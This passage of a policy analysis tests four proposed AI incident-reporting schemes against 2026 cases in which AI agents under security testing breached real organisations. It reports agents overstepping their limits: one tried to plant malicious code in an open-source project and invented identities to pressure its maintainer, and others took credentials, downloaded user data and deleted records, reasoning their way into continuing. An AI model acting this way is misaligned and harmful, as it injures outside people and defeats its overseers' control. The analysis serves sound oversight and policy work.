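AISI's case was different because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. It ran one exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst run, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped the runs within about an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm.

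Google waited about seven weeks to comment publicly, and did so only because a newspaper had asked. It argued that the breaches had done no harm and did not warrant disclosure, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal's account. Meta also confirmed its breach only after The Information reported it. OpenAI did not disclose that agents had hijacked a German-language wiki until journalists found out, according to Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

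### The events under each proposal

All four proposals predate these events, so the answers below are inferred from their texts. Each answer assumes that the proposed system was already running in early 2026, and the CSET answer also assumes that the law covered the companies involved.

| | Shrishak | Croxton and colleagues (AIIRH) | Dixon and Frase (CSET) | Shaffer Shane (CLTR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
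| Were the company breaches reportable? | As near misses if they did no harm; if serious, under a separate legal duty | Yes, voluntarily | Yes, and the companies would have had to report them | Yes, as failures of highly capable models |
| Was AISI's near miss reportable? | Yes, voluntarily | Yes, as a hazard | Yes, by law if the duty covered AISI or Anthropic | Yes, also as a failure in the government's own use of AI |
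| Who could have filed? | Developers and deployers; Irregular's position is unclear | Anyone, including Irregular | Companies by law; Irregular, staff and victims by choice | Public bodies first, so AISI before any company |
| Who would have received the report? | A trusted third party | NIST | An independent outside body, possibly a regulator | DSIT |
| What protection applied? | No names published; limited immunity from fines | Only the hub's staff would know the reporter's identity; leniency left vague | None recommended | None recommended |
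| Would other companies have heard? | Yes, through published reports without names | Perhaps, if the reporter allowed sharing | Perhaps, through an investigator's recommendations | Perhaps, through the government's response |

The first row matters most for Google. Under Shrishak's plan, reporting is compulsory for serious incidents and voluntary for near misses, so a company that believes it did no harm can decide that the compulsory route doesn't apply and the voluntary one isn't worth the effort. CSET's 2025 paper would make both compulsory, so Google would have had to report the breaches even if it called them harmless. This is the best argument for CSET's rule, which otherwise looks too broad.

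Anthropic would have found it harder to claim that nobody was harmed, because in its most serious breach a model took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Even so, California's SB 53 probably didn't require a report. Nobody was injured, and the clause on deceiving a developer doesn't seem to apply either, because Anthropic says it found no attempt by its models to evade oversight.

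The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 defines a "control incident" without reference to harm. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that one occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. AISI's near miss would count as a full incident under that definition. Anthropic's cases are less clear, because Anthropic told the models to attack a target and its instructions didn't limit where they could look.

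Irregular was in the best position to report the breaches. Each developer could see its own, but only Irregular worked with all of them and could tell that one fault had affected several companies. AIIRH would have accepted its report. A legal duty written only for developers and deployers would not have covered Irregular, so a law based on CSET's proposal should name testing firms. Irregular would also have had good reason to stay silent, since its report would have embarrassed its clients. Removing its name from the report would have done little to hide its identity, because few firms test models for Anthropic, Google and Meta.

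Protection probably mattered more to Google than to AISI, which published its own account within a week. Google says it told the authorities, so it seems to have worried less about officials than about everyone else. It had seen what happened to OpenAI, which by early August had been asked by a group of Republican state attorneys general to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. AIIRH would have kept Google's name from the public, but AIIRH staff could still have passed the report to the Justice Department.

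A strict copy of ASRS would have been worse for all three companies, because NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department with the names attached. Breaking into a computer system is a crime when a person does it on purpose, but the law is far from settled on companies whose models do it by mistake. A host that followed NASA's rule might therefore have had to hand over the reports it was set up to collect. It would need an exception for unintended actions by AI agents.

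The UK case fits Shrishak's plan best, because the useful information is how someone prevented the harm. AISI credits human review for the outcome and says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The maintainer would probably not have filed an AI report, having no obvious way of knowing that an AI agent was behind the requests. Under CLTR's plan, the report would have gone to DSIT, which AISI is part of.

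### When the first explanation is incomplete

In July Anthropic called its breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test set-up was more to blame than the models' behaviour. It based this on the models' written reasoning, which often described real systems as part of a simulation. By September it had rerun the models from points in the original transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. Clearer signs that the targets were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

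Other developers who received a warning based on Anthropic's July account would have known to check whether their test machines were connected to the internet. That was sound advice, and Anthropic still thinks isolation would have prevented the breaches. But they would have had no reason to test their models for the same habits of reasoning. A host that, like NASA, destroys its original reports and can't contact the reporter again would have no way to correct the record six weeks later.

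The same caution applies to Google's statement that its model "acted appropriately" because it stopped once it identified the systems as real. One of Anthropic's models had also stopped, which Anthropic took as encouraging in July. When Anthropic reran that model, it continued the attack on most attempts. Google's model may be more reliable, but three incidents that happened to end well can't establish that.

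Discovering this took access to the model and the full transcripts, and an analyst could not have done it from a written report. CSET's proposed investigation agency would need the same access. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has since agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four breaches. It will have wide access to transcripts and may question employees, who are free to share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks. The arrangement resembles a small version of CSET's agency, except that it required Anthropic's consent.

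Written accounts can still reveal things that a single company might miss. In two of the three breaches Anthropic disclosed in July, the model had failed to reach its fictional target before it turned to a real one. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the intended limits. AISI says this doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. But an analyst who had read both accounts could have advised every tester to check that an exercise is solvable before starting it.

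### The case that reporting would have changed nothing

Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection before its July review. The two organisations Anthropic could reach at first hadn't noticed the intrusions either. No scheme could have collected reports of the January, April or May breaches at the time if nobody knew about them. Once the breaches were known, Irregular could warn its clients directly, and on 30 July Anthropic publicly urged other developers to search their own records.

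A faster warning probably wouldn't have prevented AISI's near miss. Anthropic found its breaches on Friday 24 July, and the agents in AISI's test began to misbehave the next day. Analysts working at NASA's pace might not have got to a report filed that Friday until 31 July. AISI had also had four days to consider OpenAI's public disclosure. It says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

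A scheme might have helped in two ways, the first of which is by taking a hazard report. If the developers and Irregular were unclear about how the tests should run, an engineer could have wondered early in the year whether the machines were offline. ASRS accepts reports of such doubts from pilots, and AIIRH or CSET's voluntary channel could have accepted one here. But there is no public evidence that anyone had this doubt.

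The second is that one organisation's report can prompt another to check its own records. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find, within days, breaches that had gone unnoticed in its records for up to three months. Anthropic missed the January breach in that search and found it in August only because it was assembling transcripts for METR. If Anthropic had discovered that breach in January and told Irregular, a repair would probably have prevented the breaches in April and May.

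The four proposals concentrate on what happens after somebody notices an event. These breaches suggest that developers should also have to search their test records regularly, much as New York required its hospitals to search their own records. Such searches are feasible for a large company. Anthropic's wider search in the summer covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further breach of similar severity.
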